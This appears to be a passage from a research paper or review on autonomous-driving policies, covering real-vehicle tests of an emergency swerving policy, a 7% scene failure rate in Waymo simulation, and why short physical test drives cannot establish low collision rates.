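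Jiang and colleagues' 2026 study of emergency swerving is an exception, because their policy also beat the baselines in a real vehicle. Training on real recordings probably helped. The test is good evidence that a constrained policy can handle real tyres, steering delays and slippery surfaces. But swerving around an obstacle is a narrow skill, so the result doesn't show how the car would behave at a busy crossing.

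Performance in simulation is also still far below what public roads would require. The best agent on Waymo, P3O with the forecast, failed to reach its destination in 7% of scenes. Scenes average 130 metres, so it failed roughly once every 2 kilometres. Some of these failures will be harmless, such as running out of time, but at this rate an ordinary car trip would probably include at least one failure.

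A short drive with a real car would soon expose a failure rate that high, but it couldn't show that the rate was low. After 20 kilometres without a collision, the true rate could still plausibly be one every 7 kilometres. Physical tests of this length can show whether the brakes, sensors and steering behave as they did in the simulator, but measuring how often the car would hit someone takes far more driving.
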